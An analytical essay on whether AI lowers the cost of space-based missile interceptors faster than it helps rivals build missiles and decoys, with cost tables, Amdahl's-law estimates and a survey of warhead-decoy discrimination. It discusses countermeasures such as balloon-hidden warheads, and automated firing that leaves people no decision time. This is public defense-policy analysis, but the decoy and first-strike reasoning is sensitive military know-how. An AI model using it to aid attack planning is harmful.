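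*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that growth in investment helps a defender only if the defender actually invests, and that many companies do not. In the missile contest, the same condition applies to both states. A rival with access to cheap missiles gains nothing until it builds them, and it might hold back because of the cost, other military priorities or a belief that the orbital defense will never work.

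*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) challenges the idea that equal AI effort cancels out. It defines an arms race ratio, R, as the attacker's marginal effectiveness divided by the defender's, so a value above one means that extra AI helps the attacker more. R has two parts. The first reflects how much AI strengthens the attack directly. The second, which the paper calls the erosion premium, reflects how much the attacker's AI weakens the defender's AI:

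erosion premium = |δ′(a)| × d ÷ δ(a)

Here d is the defender's investment in AI, a is the attacker's, and δ(a) is how effective each unit of defensive AI remains. If one more unit of attacking AI makes defensive AI 5% less effective, and the defender has invested ten units, the premium adds 0.5 to R. The premium is zero when the defender has invested nothing and grows as the defender relies more on AI. A missile defense that used AI to identify warheads could face a similar effect, because a rival could use AI to design decoys against it. The paper models cybersecurity, so the size of the effect would have to be measured for missiles.

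The speedups may also be linked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defense can also accelerate offense and shift the balance in sometimes unpredictable ways. In the model above, some of what the builder spends to raise s_B might also raise s_R. For example, a tool that helps the builder design small, cheap rocket motors for interceptors would also help the rival design them for missiles, if the rival could copy the tool.

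*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term "balance" can refer to spending, damage, vulnerability or difficulty, and calls asking which side it favors "probably not so useful." It recommends asking how to push the balance toward defense instead. The warning about definitions is sound. In the leak example, an equal speedup leaves the balance unchanged when measured in dollars but worse for the builder when measured in warheads. The advice is harder to apply to orbital interceptors, because a shield that stops retaliation can make a first strike more attractive, so pushing the balance toward defense in the engineering sense might make war more likely.

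A ratio close to even would not necessarily be safer, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when offense has an intermediate one, because they then have to arm heavily to deter attacks, and any war is large. A missile shield does not fit this model neatly, since it can support an attack. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that stability would increase as a builder narrowed the eleven-to-one gap.

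### What a richer builder can afford

A state can pay more than its rival for the same result if it has more money and cares enough. Let w be the ratio of what the builder is willing to spend on this contest to what the rival is willing to spend. The builder can keep up with new missiles if w × s_B ÷ s_R is at least k. If k = 11 and w = 5, the builder needs a speedup only about twice the rival's, instead of eleven times.

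Pimpale's longer essay describes a defense that a rich country could afford even though it costs far more than the missiles it stops. He supposes that the builder needs 10,000 satellites in orbit for each missile launched from one place, so stopping a salvo of ten takes 100,000. With AI and much cheaper launches, he estimates, those satellites would cost about $20 billion, or $2 billion per missile. If a missile costs $100 million, the builder spends twenty times as much as the attacker. The United States could still afford this, since it spends more than $800 billion a year on defense.

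The defense is affordable because the salvo is small. A salvo of 100 would need a million satellites and about $200 billion. Pimpale therefore relies on a first strike to destroy most of the rival's weapons before they can be launched. He thinks that defense against a fully intact arsenal is "probably still implausible" even with AI. So a wealthy builder might overcome a bad ratio against a handful of surviving missiles, and the rival's best response would be to make sure more missiles survived the first strike.

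An equal speedup makes this kind of defense more affordable without improving the ratio of its cost to that of the missiles. If AI cut costs tenfold on both sides, a government that would not spend $118 billion on the Hami constellation might spend $11.8 billion. The rival could also buy ten times as many missiles for the same money, but if it thinks it already has enough, it may not notice that it needs more.

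### Why a large speedup in design can be a small speedup overall

The model so far treats s_B and s_R as speedups of the whole job. AI speeds up particular tasks, and a job also includes tasks that it barely affects. Set the cost of the whole job at 1. Let p be the share of the cost that AI affects and s the factor by which AI cuts that share. The rest still costs 1 − p, and the affected share now costs p ÷ s. Dividing the old cost by the new one gives:

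overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If AI does half of a job ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If AI did that half instantly, the speedup would be 2. To make the whole job ten times faster, AI has to speed up parts that take at least 90% of the time, and if they take exactly 90%, it has to do them instantly.

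The law also applies to time. Suppose a program takes ten years, five for design and five for testing and construction. Designing ten times faster shortens it to five and a half years. Pimpale himself cites Amdahl's law in his longer essay, writing that however capable AI becomes, a development program will eventually have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results.

In the Hami constellation, launch makes up about 70% of the cost at today's commercial price. If AI made the satellites ten times cheaper without changing launch prices, the whole constellation would be only 1.4 times cheaper, and free satellites would raise that only slightly. At the $500 per kilogram that the Congressional Budget Office assumed, launch would be about a fifth of the cost, and the same tenfold reduction would make the constellation 3.4 times cheaper. Cheaper launches therefore make AI more useful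 to the builder, even if AI did nothing to lower launch prices.

Pimpale's spending figures for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, allow a similar check on the forecast of a tenfold saving. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of the companies' spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and contracts take 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of making and launching their products. If AI made all the research and overheads ten times cheaper and did nothing for the rest, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.6. Even if AI eliminated research and overheads entirely, it would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs for total costs to fall tenfold.

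Pimpale argues that much of the production cost is really engineering cost. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of units. If that is true of most components, p could be close to 90%. But testing is partly physical, and spending by launch companies is only a rough guide to the cost of interceptors, which nobody has produced in quantity.

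He also gives an example where p is small. He expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor to about $3 million, but each one sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labor and materials that AI would hardly affect. Even making the interceptor free would then cut the combined cost by only an eighth. He suggests putting several interceptors in each silo to spread its cost.

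The rival's silos are subject to the same limit. Suppose that $21 million of China's $100 million is for the silo and that AI makes everything else ten times cheaper. A missile and silo would then cost about $29 million, so China's overall speedup would be about 3.5. If the builder also saved tenfold on satellites but still paid today's launch price, it would pay about $780 million per Chinese missile. The ratio would rise from 11:1 to 27:1 against the builder, even though both states had the same AI and it worked equally well on every task it could speed up. At the lower launch price, the ratio would be about 4:1 both before and after.

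## How far could AI cut the cost and reaction time of interceptors in orbit?

With AI, the cost of stopping one more missile at Hami could fall below the illustrative $100 million for the missile and its silo, but only if satellite launches also become about ten times cheaper. If satellites fall to the price Pimpale forecasts and launches stay at today's commercial price, stopping each additional missile would still cost about $770 million. If launches also fall to the price he expects from SpaceX's Starship, it would cost about $43 million. Faster automated decisions could shrink the Hami constellation by up to 30%, but would leave almost no time for a person to decide.

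### Designing and testing an interceptor

Pimpale argues that aerospace manufacturing is mostly office work, which AI can take over. He cites a 2021 article by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that scored industries by their exposure to AI. Aerospace manufacturing scored 0.519, in the 70th percentile. Real estate scored about the same, which doesn't imply that buildings will soon be ten times cheaper. The score is a reason to expect AI to change the work, but it doesn't measure how much money that would save.

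His other evidence is the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly, whose costs are hard to split into work that AI can do and work that it can't. Their research spending includes propellant, test facilities and hardware as well as engineers' pay, and their production costs include test engineers as well as welders. The saving of 1.8 to 2.6 times calculated from those accounts could therefore be too high or too low.

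Among engineering tasks, AI is most advanced at software. Pimpale notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the existing ground-based interceptor program had problems with software, digital models and communication between agencies. AI could help with all of these. He is less sure about mechanical design, because the AI models of 2026 still made frequent mistakes in physical reasoning. He expects AI companies to fix this once they think it is worth paying for the training data, and he points to Anthropic's demonstration of 3D modeling with its Claude Fable 5 model.

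The budget for Brilliant Pebbles gives a more direct idea of how much of an orbital interceptor's price is overhead. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute cite a 1991 audit that priced 4,600 interceptors at $1.6 billion and their protective housings at $0.9 billion. Another $3.9 billion, or 61% of the total, would have gone to overhead such as project management, procurement fees and facilities integration. If AI had eliminated all of that overhead, the price of each interceptor would have fallen by a factor of 2.6, from about $3.4 million in today's money to $1.3 million.

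But the researchers already used a price of $1.3 million for Hami. AI would have to remove all the overhead just to reach that price, and any further saving would have to come from parts and assembly.

Design costs also matter less when a builder buys in bulk. Pimpale's star trackers are expensive largely because their makers sell so few. A builder equipping 27,319 satellites would spread the cost of engineering and testing over far more units, even if people did all the work. Some of the savings from AI would therefore overlap with those from mass production, so a forecast can't count both in full.

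Qualification means proving that a part will survive launch and work in orbit. Pimpale expects larger savings here for military products than for civilian ones, because military rules demand more documentation and staff with security clearances are scarce and expensive. An AI would need clearance only once, he says, and any number of copies could then do the work. That argument is convincing for paperwork but not for flight tests, because each test of a Golden Dome prototype will need a rocket and time to study the result. AI can help engineers learn more from each flight, but they will still have to wait between flights.

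AI might help the builder most by making interceptors hit more often. In the figures Pimpale uses, an existing ground-based interceptor has a 55% chance of destroying its target. He thinks the kill vehicle could improve quickly, since its performance depends heavily on software and it is much cheaper to test than a rocket. If misses are independent, a builder whose interceptors hit 55% of the time needs four per missile to have at least a 95% chance of stopping it. At 80% it needs two, and at 95% only one. Nobody knows how often an orbital interceptor would hit a boosting missile. But if it did no better than the ground-based ones, raising its hit rate to 95% would save the builder as much as cutting every cost by three quarters. The cost estimate for the Hami constellation already assumes perfect accuracy, so better accuracy would make that estimate more realistic but not lower it.

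### Building them in quantity

Pimpale forecasts that the price of a ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million, the figure the head of the Missile Defense Agency gave in 2011, to about $3 million. Only part of that fall would come from AI, because he thinks a company like SpaceX could make the same interceptor without AI for a quarter of the price, or about $17.5 million. AI would then have to cut the price to about a sixth of that.

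As evidence for the first step, he cites the price of putting a kilogram into orbit, about $12,900 on the Antares rocket and about $2,900 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The maker of Antares also builds the interceptor's booster. The Antares price is about four and a half times the Falcon 9 price, though he calls the gap sixfold.

For the second step, Pimpale uses Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket, which he considers a good stand-in for the booster. Each Electron launch cost the company $5.7 million, according to its 2024 filings. He expects a booster to cost $1 million to $2 million, so AI would have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of that cost. He thinks it could, because the $5.7 million includes salaries and research on future rockets.

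Pimpale starts from a 1988 audit that put the production of "several thousand" Brilliant Pebbles at $1.6 billion, or roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. He guesses that AI and mass production would cut the cost of each to between $50,000 and $200,000, and uses $100,000. He assumes that each interceptor weighs about 1,000 kilograms and that Starship will carry cargo for $100 per kilogram, so launching each one adds another $100,000. His total for 100,000 orbital interceptors is about $20 billion, half for building them and half for launching them.

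The $100,000 price per interceptor is the weakest number in this calculation. The $1.6 billion matches the 1991 audit's figure for interceptors without their housings or any overhead. Those interceptors were supposed to weigh about 45 kilograms, and Pimpale's weigh about 20 times as much. Pimpale concedes that the semiconductors and optics would not get much cheaper, yet his price for a complete interceptor, including its rocket motor, sensors and housing, is about what a single star tracker can cost today.

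He is more cautious about production. He expects AI to handle the design of a cheap interceptor well, since that is a software and electronics problem. Building hundreds of thousands on schedule and to a consistent quality depends on know-how that workers rarely write down, and he calls this the largest technical uncertainty in his argument. He estimates that construction would take three to five years, limited more by production lines and launches than by design. Better robots could shorten that, but his forecast does not rely on them.

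### Measured speedups

Pimpale's cost figures are forecasts for the mid-2030s, and neither an exposure score nor a company's accounts can measure how much faster AI makes engineers. Researchers have better measurements for software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

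Coding activity rose to as much as 2.8 times its old level, but output rose to only 1.3 times. Amdahl's law gives the same result if coding is a little over a third of the work of producing a release. An interceptor goes through more steps after coding than an app does, including fabrication, ground tests and launch. If AI's effect on software carries over to interceptors, a large speedup in design would speed up the whole program much less.

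The first milestone in the Golden Dome competition suggests that software for controlling interceptors is hard even for strong firms. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems lost their places in the control software part of the contest, and the Pentagon dropped Firefly and Booz Allen Hamilton from the work on launching interceptors from satellites, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, a Russian-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. These results don't measure how much AI helped the firms, but they show that experience with rockets and satellites was not enough to pass.

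Prices for existing interceptors have not fallen either. The SM-3 Block IIA will cost nearly $30 million in 2027, up from around $27 million before fiscal year 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Inflation may explain much of the rise, and a factory building an established design has less to gain from AI than a new program does.

### How weight limits the savings

An interceptor is heavy because it has to carry enough propellant to reach a missile within a couple of minutes. The satellite in the Hami case, which carries a 4 km/s interceptor, has a mass of 715 kilograms, calculated with a method that David Wright published in *Science & Global Security* in 2026. The fueled kill vehicle accounts for 95 kilograms, the booster for 415 and the housing for 205. Each additional 2 kilometers per second of interceptor speed makes the satellite about 2.6 to 3 times heavier, because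 the booster must also accelerate its own extra propellant.

According to defensehub's summary, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, Wright also calculated that Booz Allen's satellites would have to weigh about 2,490 kilograms each, instead of the proposed 40 to 80, to hit missiles in the boost phase, even if they were spread evenly around the Earth. Satellites of 240 kilograms, three times the proposed maximum, would leave more than three-quarters of the sky at middle latitudes undefended. For the same coverage, lighter satellites would therefore require a larger fleet.

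Pimpale's figure of 1,000 kilograms is consistent with these estimates, since it falls between the masses that Wright's method gives for 4 km/s and 6 km/s interceptors. His $20 billion figure therefore depends much more on the prices he assumes than on his physics.

At today's commercial price, each satellite costs about $3 million to launch. The 248 satellites needed to counter one more missile from Hami would weigh about 178 tonnes, or ten full loads for a Falcon 9. If the satellites cost a tenth as much to build, the upfront cost would fall by only 27%, because they would still need ten launches.

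AI could also save on launches by making the kill vehicle lighter. Each kilogram removed from it takes about 7.5 kilograms off the satellite, because the booster and housing shrink in proportion. Halving the kill vehicle's weight would cut the up-front cost of the Hami constellation by about 35%, more than making the hardware ten times cheaper would. But Wright's estimate already allows for technological progress since earlier studies, and better electronics would affect less than a third of the kill vehicle's weight, because the rest is propellant and tanks.

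### Launch or satellites: which costs more?

Most analysts find, as the CBO does, that satellites cost far more than launches. The Hami case is the exception, because it pairs a very cheap satellite with today's launch price. According to Defense One (2026), leaving the interceptors out of the CBO's system would cut its 20-year cost from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected that Golden Dome would cost from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

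The table shows how much it would cost up front to stop one more Hami missile at each combination of satellite and launch prices, assuming 715-kilogram satellites and a 30-second release time.

| Price of each satellite | Launch at $4,200 per kg | Launch at $500 per kg | Launch at $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (Pimpale's forecast) | $770 million | $114 million | $43 million |
| $1.3 million (Foreign Policy Research Institute) | $1.07 billion | $410 million | $340 million |
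| $2.2 million (a tenth of the CBO's price) | $1.29 billion | $640 million | $560 million |
| $22 million (CBO) | $6.2 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.5 billion |

If the CBO's satellite price is right, AI could save a lot. At the CBO's launch price, making the satellites ten times cheaper would cut the cost per missile from $5.6 billion to $640 million, still more than six times the illustrative price of a missile and silo. If the lower satellite price is right, AI can save little until launches become cheaper.

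The starting price of the satellites also determines how large an AI speedup the builder needs. If launches fell to $100 per kilogram, bringing the cost per missile down to $100 million would require satellites that now cost $1.3 million to become about four times cheaper, and satellites that now cost $22 million to become about 66 times cheaper. Nobody yet knows which price is closer to what the builder would pay, but the CBO's figure is closer to what the United States has paid for comparable hardware, including the ground-based kill vehicle.

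A large saving on one expense can lower the total cost by much less, as falling launch prices have shown. When the CBO repriced the two older studies in 2025 with launches about 90% cheaper, their totals fell by only 35% to 39%, to $161 billion and $542 billion, because the interceptors cost the same as before, Defense News reported.

Further falls in launch prices depend mainly on SpaceX, which raised the price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch to $74 million in early 2026. A builder that owned its rockets and launched at SpaceX's own lowest reported cost would pay about $52 billion for the Hami constellation instead of $118 billion. That would save more than getting the satellites for free, and it requires no AI. The US military, however, may pay more than the commercial price. Reports in 2020 suggested the Air Force paid about 50% more than civilian customers for Falcon 9 launches.

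The CBO's $500 per kilogram and Pimpale's $100 are both forecasts for Starship, which was still in development when the CBO published its estimate in May 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers did not use a Starship price because they expect SpaceX to reserve the rocket largely for its own Starlink satellites and for data centers in orbit, as Elon Musk has suggested. If they are right, demand for AI computing could keep launch prices high for a builder of interceptors, even if AI makes the interceptors themselves cheaper.

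### Replacing the fleet every five years

Interceptors have to orbit at roughly 300 to 500 kilometers to reach a missile during its boost phase, according to the CBO report that The War Zone quotes. Air drag at that height limits their lifespan to five years, and AI can't change this. Interceptors in a higher orbit would last longer but be farther from their targets.

Refueling the satellites in orbit might extend their lives, and AI could help spacecraft meet and dock safely thousands of times. But the satellites would need fuel ports, which would make them more expensive, and their other parts would still wear out. Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* points out that refueling 7,800 interceptors would probably require a separate constellation of tankers, and that replacing a $22 million satellite is likely to be much cheaper. If AI made the satellites cheaper, refueling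 would make even less sense.

The builder therefore has to keep producing satellites for as long as the constellation operates. Sustaining the Hami constellation takes about 5,500 new satellites and 220 Falcon 9 launches a year. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would need 20,000 replacements a year, at an annual cost of $4 billion at his prices. His $20 billion figure doesn't include this. If building the fleet took five years, the upper end of his range, the first satellites would be falling out of orbit as the last ones went up.

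Constant replacement does help a builder with good AI, because any improvement in design or price reaches the whole fleet within five years, much sooner than it would reach a ground-based fleet. If AI halved the cost of a satellite and its launch, the yearly bill for the Hami constellation would soon fall from $23.5 billion to about $12 billion.

### Reacting faster

Releasing interceptors sooner can also save money, because each one has longer to fly and the fleet can be smaller. The table shows how many 4 km/s interceptors are needed for three release times, as calculated by Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers.

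| Target | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | Reduction from 45 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hypothetical fast-burning North Korean missiles | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 | 58% |
| 110 Chinese missiles at Hami | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 | 30% |
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 | 17% |

Against missiles launched from Hami, cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 saves about $43 billion up front and almost $9 billion a year. The saving is proportionally largest against missiles that burn out quickly, because 30 seconds is a larger share of the time available. The constellation's size depends on the burn time minus the release time, so a rival could cancel the saving by building missiles that burn out 30 seconds sooner.

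AI could shorten only part of the release time. A 2003 American Physical Society study assumed that clouds would hide a missile until it had climbed to 7 kilometers, which takes a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds. The system would then need another 15 seconds to work out what the missile was and where it was going. Software could shorten those last 15 seconds, but even if it eliminated them, the release time would still be 30 seconds and the Hami constellation would shrink by only 17%. To get down to 15 seconds, the builder would also need sensors that detect launches sooner. The researchers' 15-second case assumes a breakthrough in sensing as well as a highly automated command system.

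The CBO's estimate of 7,800 satellites may already include this gain. The CBO does not state a release time, but Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers inferred from their own model that it used about 15 seconds. If so, speeding up decisions with AI could not reduce the number of satellites, and a slower system would need more than 7,800.

Another way to save time is to launch interceptors before knowing exactly where the missile is headed. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, simulated interceptors that set off as soon as the system identified a threat and corrected their course as better tracking data arrived. They found that this could substantially reduce the number of interceptors needed. This approach would require motors with widely variable thrust, and it depends on detecting the launch early, which they left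 for later work. AI might help by predicting the missile's path from the first seconds of tracking.

A 15-second release time leaves a person "functionally no decision time," according to researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. They warn that the system could fire at a peaceful space launch, a research rocket or a false signal. Firing on another country's space launch by mistake could start the war that the defense was meant to prevent.

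A builder that buys the smaller constellation can't easily decide later to have people check each launch. If it built 22,985 satellites for Hami and then kept a 45-second release time to allow those checks, the fleet could stop only about 77 of the 110 missiles. Saving the $43 billion therefore means relying on automatic firing.

A government that built the shield only for protection would have to leave automatic firing on all the time, because it could not know when an attack would come. A government planning a first strike could keep people in charge until it attacked, then switch to automatic firing for the few hours when almost any launch from the rival's territory would be retaliation.

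## Does AI help more in spotting decoys or in making them?

AI probably helps the rival more, as long as the builder can only look at the objects a missile releases. Software can learn to use any difference between a warhead and a decoy that sensors record, but the rival decides how large that difference is. The builder might get around this by nudging each object with a laser pulse, which would show which ones were heavy. No country has publicly fielded such a system. If one worked, the builder could also attack warheads during the long midcourse phase, and so would need fewer orbital interceptors.

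### Why light decoys keep up with heavy warheads

Gravity accelerates every object at the same rate, whatever its weight. Once a missile's motors stop, a warhead's path through space depends only on its position and velocity at release. A hollow balloon that leaves the missile with the same velocity therefore stays close to the warhead until both fall back into the atmosphere.

Air separates them because drag slows light objects more than heavy ones:

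deceleration = ½ × ρ × v² × C × A ÷ m

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, C depends on its shape, A is its frontal area and m is its mass. A balloon with the same size and shape as a warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows down a hundred times as sharply. In space ρ is almost zero, so this difference disappears.

A defender can wait for the atmosphere to separate decoys from warheads, but that leaves very little time to intercept the warheads. According to Pimpale, the United States designed its Sprint missile in the 1960s to do this. Sprint would have hit warheads below 37 miles, a few seconds before they reached their targets. Each battery covered so small an area that a large city might have needed several.

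In space, the defender has to tell warheads from decoys by their appearance. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that every object looks like a point of light to the kill vehicle until one or two seconds before impact, when the kill vehicle can no longer change course by more than about 20 meters. Until then, it can measure only each point's brightness at several infrared wavelengths and how that brightness fluctuates. Radars and satellites can add other measurements, but the rival also controls what they can detect.

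### Disguising the warhead

The obvious decoy is a lightweight copy of a warhead, but a convincing one is hard to make. When critics attacked its missile defense plans in 2000, the Pentagon argued that a decoy can copy a warhead's heat, speed, radar reflection or size, but can't copy everything unless it matches the warhead's size and weight, according to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000). A decoy that big and heavy would take up room that the missile could use for a real warhead.

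Three months earlier, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000), a group of physicists and engineers convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, had pointed out in *Countermeasures* that the attacker can instead make the warhead look like a decoy. They called this anti-simulation. In their main example, the attacker puts the warhead inside a light metallized balloon and releases it with many similar empty ones. None of the balloons has to look like a warhead. The defender has to shoot at all of them and runs out of interceptors.

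Most of the Pentagon's argument doesn't apply to this tactic, since the sensors detect the balloon and not its contents. A warhead might still slightly change the balloon's temperature or the way it moves. In 2000, Sessler and colleagues concluded that an attacker could hide these signs from all the infrared sensors and radars planned at the time. Sensors have improved since then, so the study cannot show that the signs would still be too faint to detect.

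The group also argued that the attacker has several built-in advantages. The defender has to choose its technology first, so the attacker can design countermeasures against it. The defender's job is also technically harder, and its system has to work the first time and be nearly perfect against nuclear weapons.

Their study assumed that any state able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures that worked. That is debatable for a new missile power with little chance to test them, but safer to assume for Russia and China. According to Sessler and colleagues, all five countries that had deployed long-range ballistic missiles by 2000, including those two, had developed countermeasures for them.

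### What US intercept tests have shown

The United States has tested the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California against decoys, but only ones that were easy to recognize. In two early flights, in 1997 and 1998, the kill vehicle observed a group of objects as it flew past, without trying to hit any of them. According to Wright, it could not tell some of the objects from the mock warhead, and later tests left those objects out.

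His review covers the 18 intercept tests from 1999 to 2017. By his account, the interceptor hit the mock warhead with decoys present in seven of them. In the other 11, the interceptor failed, the decoys did not deploy, or the test included no decoys. The balloon in the first test looked about six times as bright as the warhead to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor. Some later tests added small balloons that were probably a third to a half as bright as the warhead.

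The testers also gave the kill vehicle a description of each object in advance. In a test in 2000, the decoy balloon did not inflate properly, so it no longer matched its description. "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," Ronald Kadish, who ran the program, said on camera, and he called this a problem for the system. The test failed for another reason, so it did not show how serious the problem was. An enemy would not supply a description at all.

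The geometry of at least one test helped too. In 2001 the target missile released its objects so that they lined up along the kill vehicle's line of sight, and all of them stayed in view until late in the approach. If they had been spread out sideways, the kill vehicle would have had to keep turning to see each one during the last 70 seconds.

The tests show that a kill vehicle can manage the difficult task of hitting a warhead at a closing speed of more than 7 kilometers per second, but they provide almost no evidence that it can choose the right target. They don't prove that discrimination is impossible either, because no test on the public record has included a hard case. Wright was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the program, but supporters of midcourse defense have reached a similar conclusion. The National Research Council recommended expanding the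 ground-based system in 2012, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, its report stressed that the United States had not demonstrated a way to tell warheads from decoys. The 2026 War on the Rocks analysis describes the tests as scripted for success and lacking sophisticated decoys, so the flights since Wright's review do not seem to have provided the missing evidence.

### How much better software can add

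Discrimination software can make two kinds of error. It can miss a warhead, which then gets through, or it can mistake a decoy for a warhead, which wastes an interceptor. Let d be the share of warheads that the software flags and f the share of decoys that it flags by mistake. For W warheads and N decoys:

objects to shoot at = d × W + f × N

warheads ignored = (1 − d) × W

Suppose a single submarine launches 100 warheads, each with ten decoys. The table shows what the defender faces at different error rates, assuming it fires one interceptor at each flagged object and never misses.

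| Warheads flagged | Decoys flagged | Objects to shoot at | Warheads ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 109 | 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 145 | 5 |
| 87% | 13% | 217 | 13 |
| 99% | 99% (software cannot tell them apart) | 1,089 | 1 |

Even software that correctly identifies 95% of nuclear warheads would let five out of 100 through, and more interceptors would not help, because the defender never fires at warheads the software mistakes for decoys. The defender could set the software to flag more objects as warheads, but would then waste more shots on decoys.

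With a given set of sensors, no software can raise d − f above the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the readings from warheads differ from the readings from decoys. If the readings overlap completely, this limit is zero, and software that flags 99% of the warheads must also flag 99% of the decoys. AI can bring the software closer to the limit, but the limit rises only if the builder takes better measurements or the rival makes a worse disguise.

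The published work on machine learning doesn't show the highest accuracy possible with real warheads. The highest and lowest accuracies in the table come from Youssef, Schuette and colleagues, who found reported accuracies of 87% to 99% for software that sorts radar and other radio signals into two to twelve types. Those figures are for radio signals in general, not warheads. Researchers typically trained the software on hundreds to thousands of examples of each type, which Youssef and colleagues say are difficult and expensive to collect. They also say that existing methods have problems with robustness and consistency.

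Researchers often try to identify warheads by the small frequency shifts that an object's spinning or wobbling adds to its radar echo. A warhead and a light decoy tend to move differently, so these shifts can reveal a decoy. Ilioudis, Cao and colleagues combined several such techniques and tested them on simulated and real data. Many other researchers have only simulated echoes to work with. Even in simulations, the two signals can look alike when the decoy swings and the warhead wobbles through small angles.

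Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, combined the judgments of several sensors and took account of each one's reliability, but still wrote that recognizing warheads in midcourse "remains a challenging issue." High accuracy in this literature means the software can separate the objects its designers chose to measure or simulate. Those objects may not match the decoys Russia and China would use in a war, because neither country publishes its decoys' signatures.

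### How AI could help the builder

The builder's simplest option is to combine more kinds of measurement. A decoy that matches a warhead in infrared may not match it on radar, and one that matches both may tumble differently. When satellites, ground radars and sensors on the interceptors all track the same objects, the rival's decoys have to match the warhead on every feature at once. AI is well suited to comparing these readings, and the Pentagon's argument from 2000 is strongest here. But combining sensors helps much less against a warhead inside a balloon, because they all measure the same balloon.

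The builder could also shoot at everything instead of trying to tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale expects AI to make it affordable to deploy hundreds of ground-based interceptor missiles with tens of kill vehicles each. He thinks they could handle 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. Ten convincing decoys per warhead would raise the number of objects to 3,520. Two hundred interceptor missiles with 20 kill vehicles each could cover them if every kill vehicle hit its target. The builder would need about 700 interceptor missiles to take four shots at each object, given the 55% success rate that Pimpale gives for today's interceptors.

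This approach compares the price of a kill vehicle with that of a balloon. The lightest kill vehicle in an earlier US program was supposed to weigh about 10 pounds, and it needed sensors, thrusters and a computer. An empty balloon needs none of these and can weigh much less. If AI made kill vehicles and balloons ten times cheaper, the rival could still add a balloon for less than the builder would pay to add a kill vehicle.

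Pimpale's more promising proposal is to hit each object with a laser pulse, which engineers call interactive discrimination. The pulse boils off a thin layer of the surface, and the escaping vapor pushes the object. The change in speed is the size of the push divided by the object's mass. If a pulse changed the speed of a one-kilogram balloon by 1 meter per second, the same push would change the speed of a 200-kilogram warhead by only 5 millimeters per second. A minute later, the balloon would be 60 meters off its old path and the warhead 30 centimeters off. (These weights are illustrative.)

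Unlike a camera or a radar, this method measures weight, the one feature a light decoy cannot copy. In principle, it could also expose a warhead disguised as a balloon. It raises the ceiling described above, so software would no longer depend on faint differences in appearance.

The idea of using beams to sort warheads from decoys dates from the Reagan-era missile defense program, which moved toward it from trying to destroy warheads with beams because sorting takes less energy. Pimpale favors solid-state lasers, which run on electricity. Lockheed Martin built one in 2023 with a continuous output of 300 kilowatts. Pimpale thinks AI could speed up their development because engineers can do most of the testing on the ground. He would put the lasers in orbit, and he considers them safe enough there because few of the rival's anti-satellite weapons would survive a first strike.

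The War on the Rocks analysis argues that directed-energy weapons able to destroy missiles or warheads would take decades to develop, if they are feasible at all. This objection is weaker against lasers that only nudge their targets. But a defense using these lasers would still have to find, track and hit small objects across great distances, then measure how far each one moved. Pimpale notes that designers of directed-energy weapons had trouble telling whether their beams had hit anything.

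More decoys also leave a laser less time for each object. One laser with a clear view of 1,100 objects for 30 minutes would have about 1.6 seconds for each. A fleet of lasers would have more time, but the rival could respond with more balloons, or with a few heavier decoys if it carried fewer warheads.

### How AI could help the rival

The rival's main advantage is that the builder has no examples of the rival's wartime decoys to learn from. In US tests, the kill vehicle compared what it detected with descriptions the testers had stored beforehand. Machine learning would replace the descriptions with training examples, but the builder would still have to get those examples. It can watch the rival's test flights and gather intelligence on the rival's designs, but the rival can leave its best decoys out of those flights, or develop several kinds and let the builder see only one.

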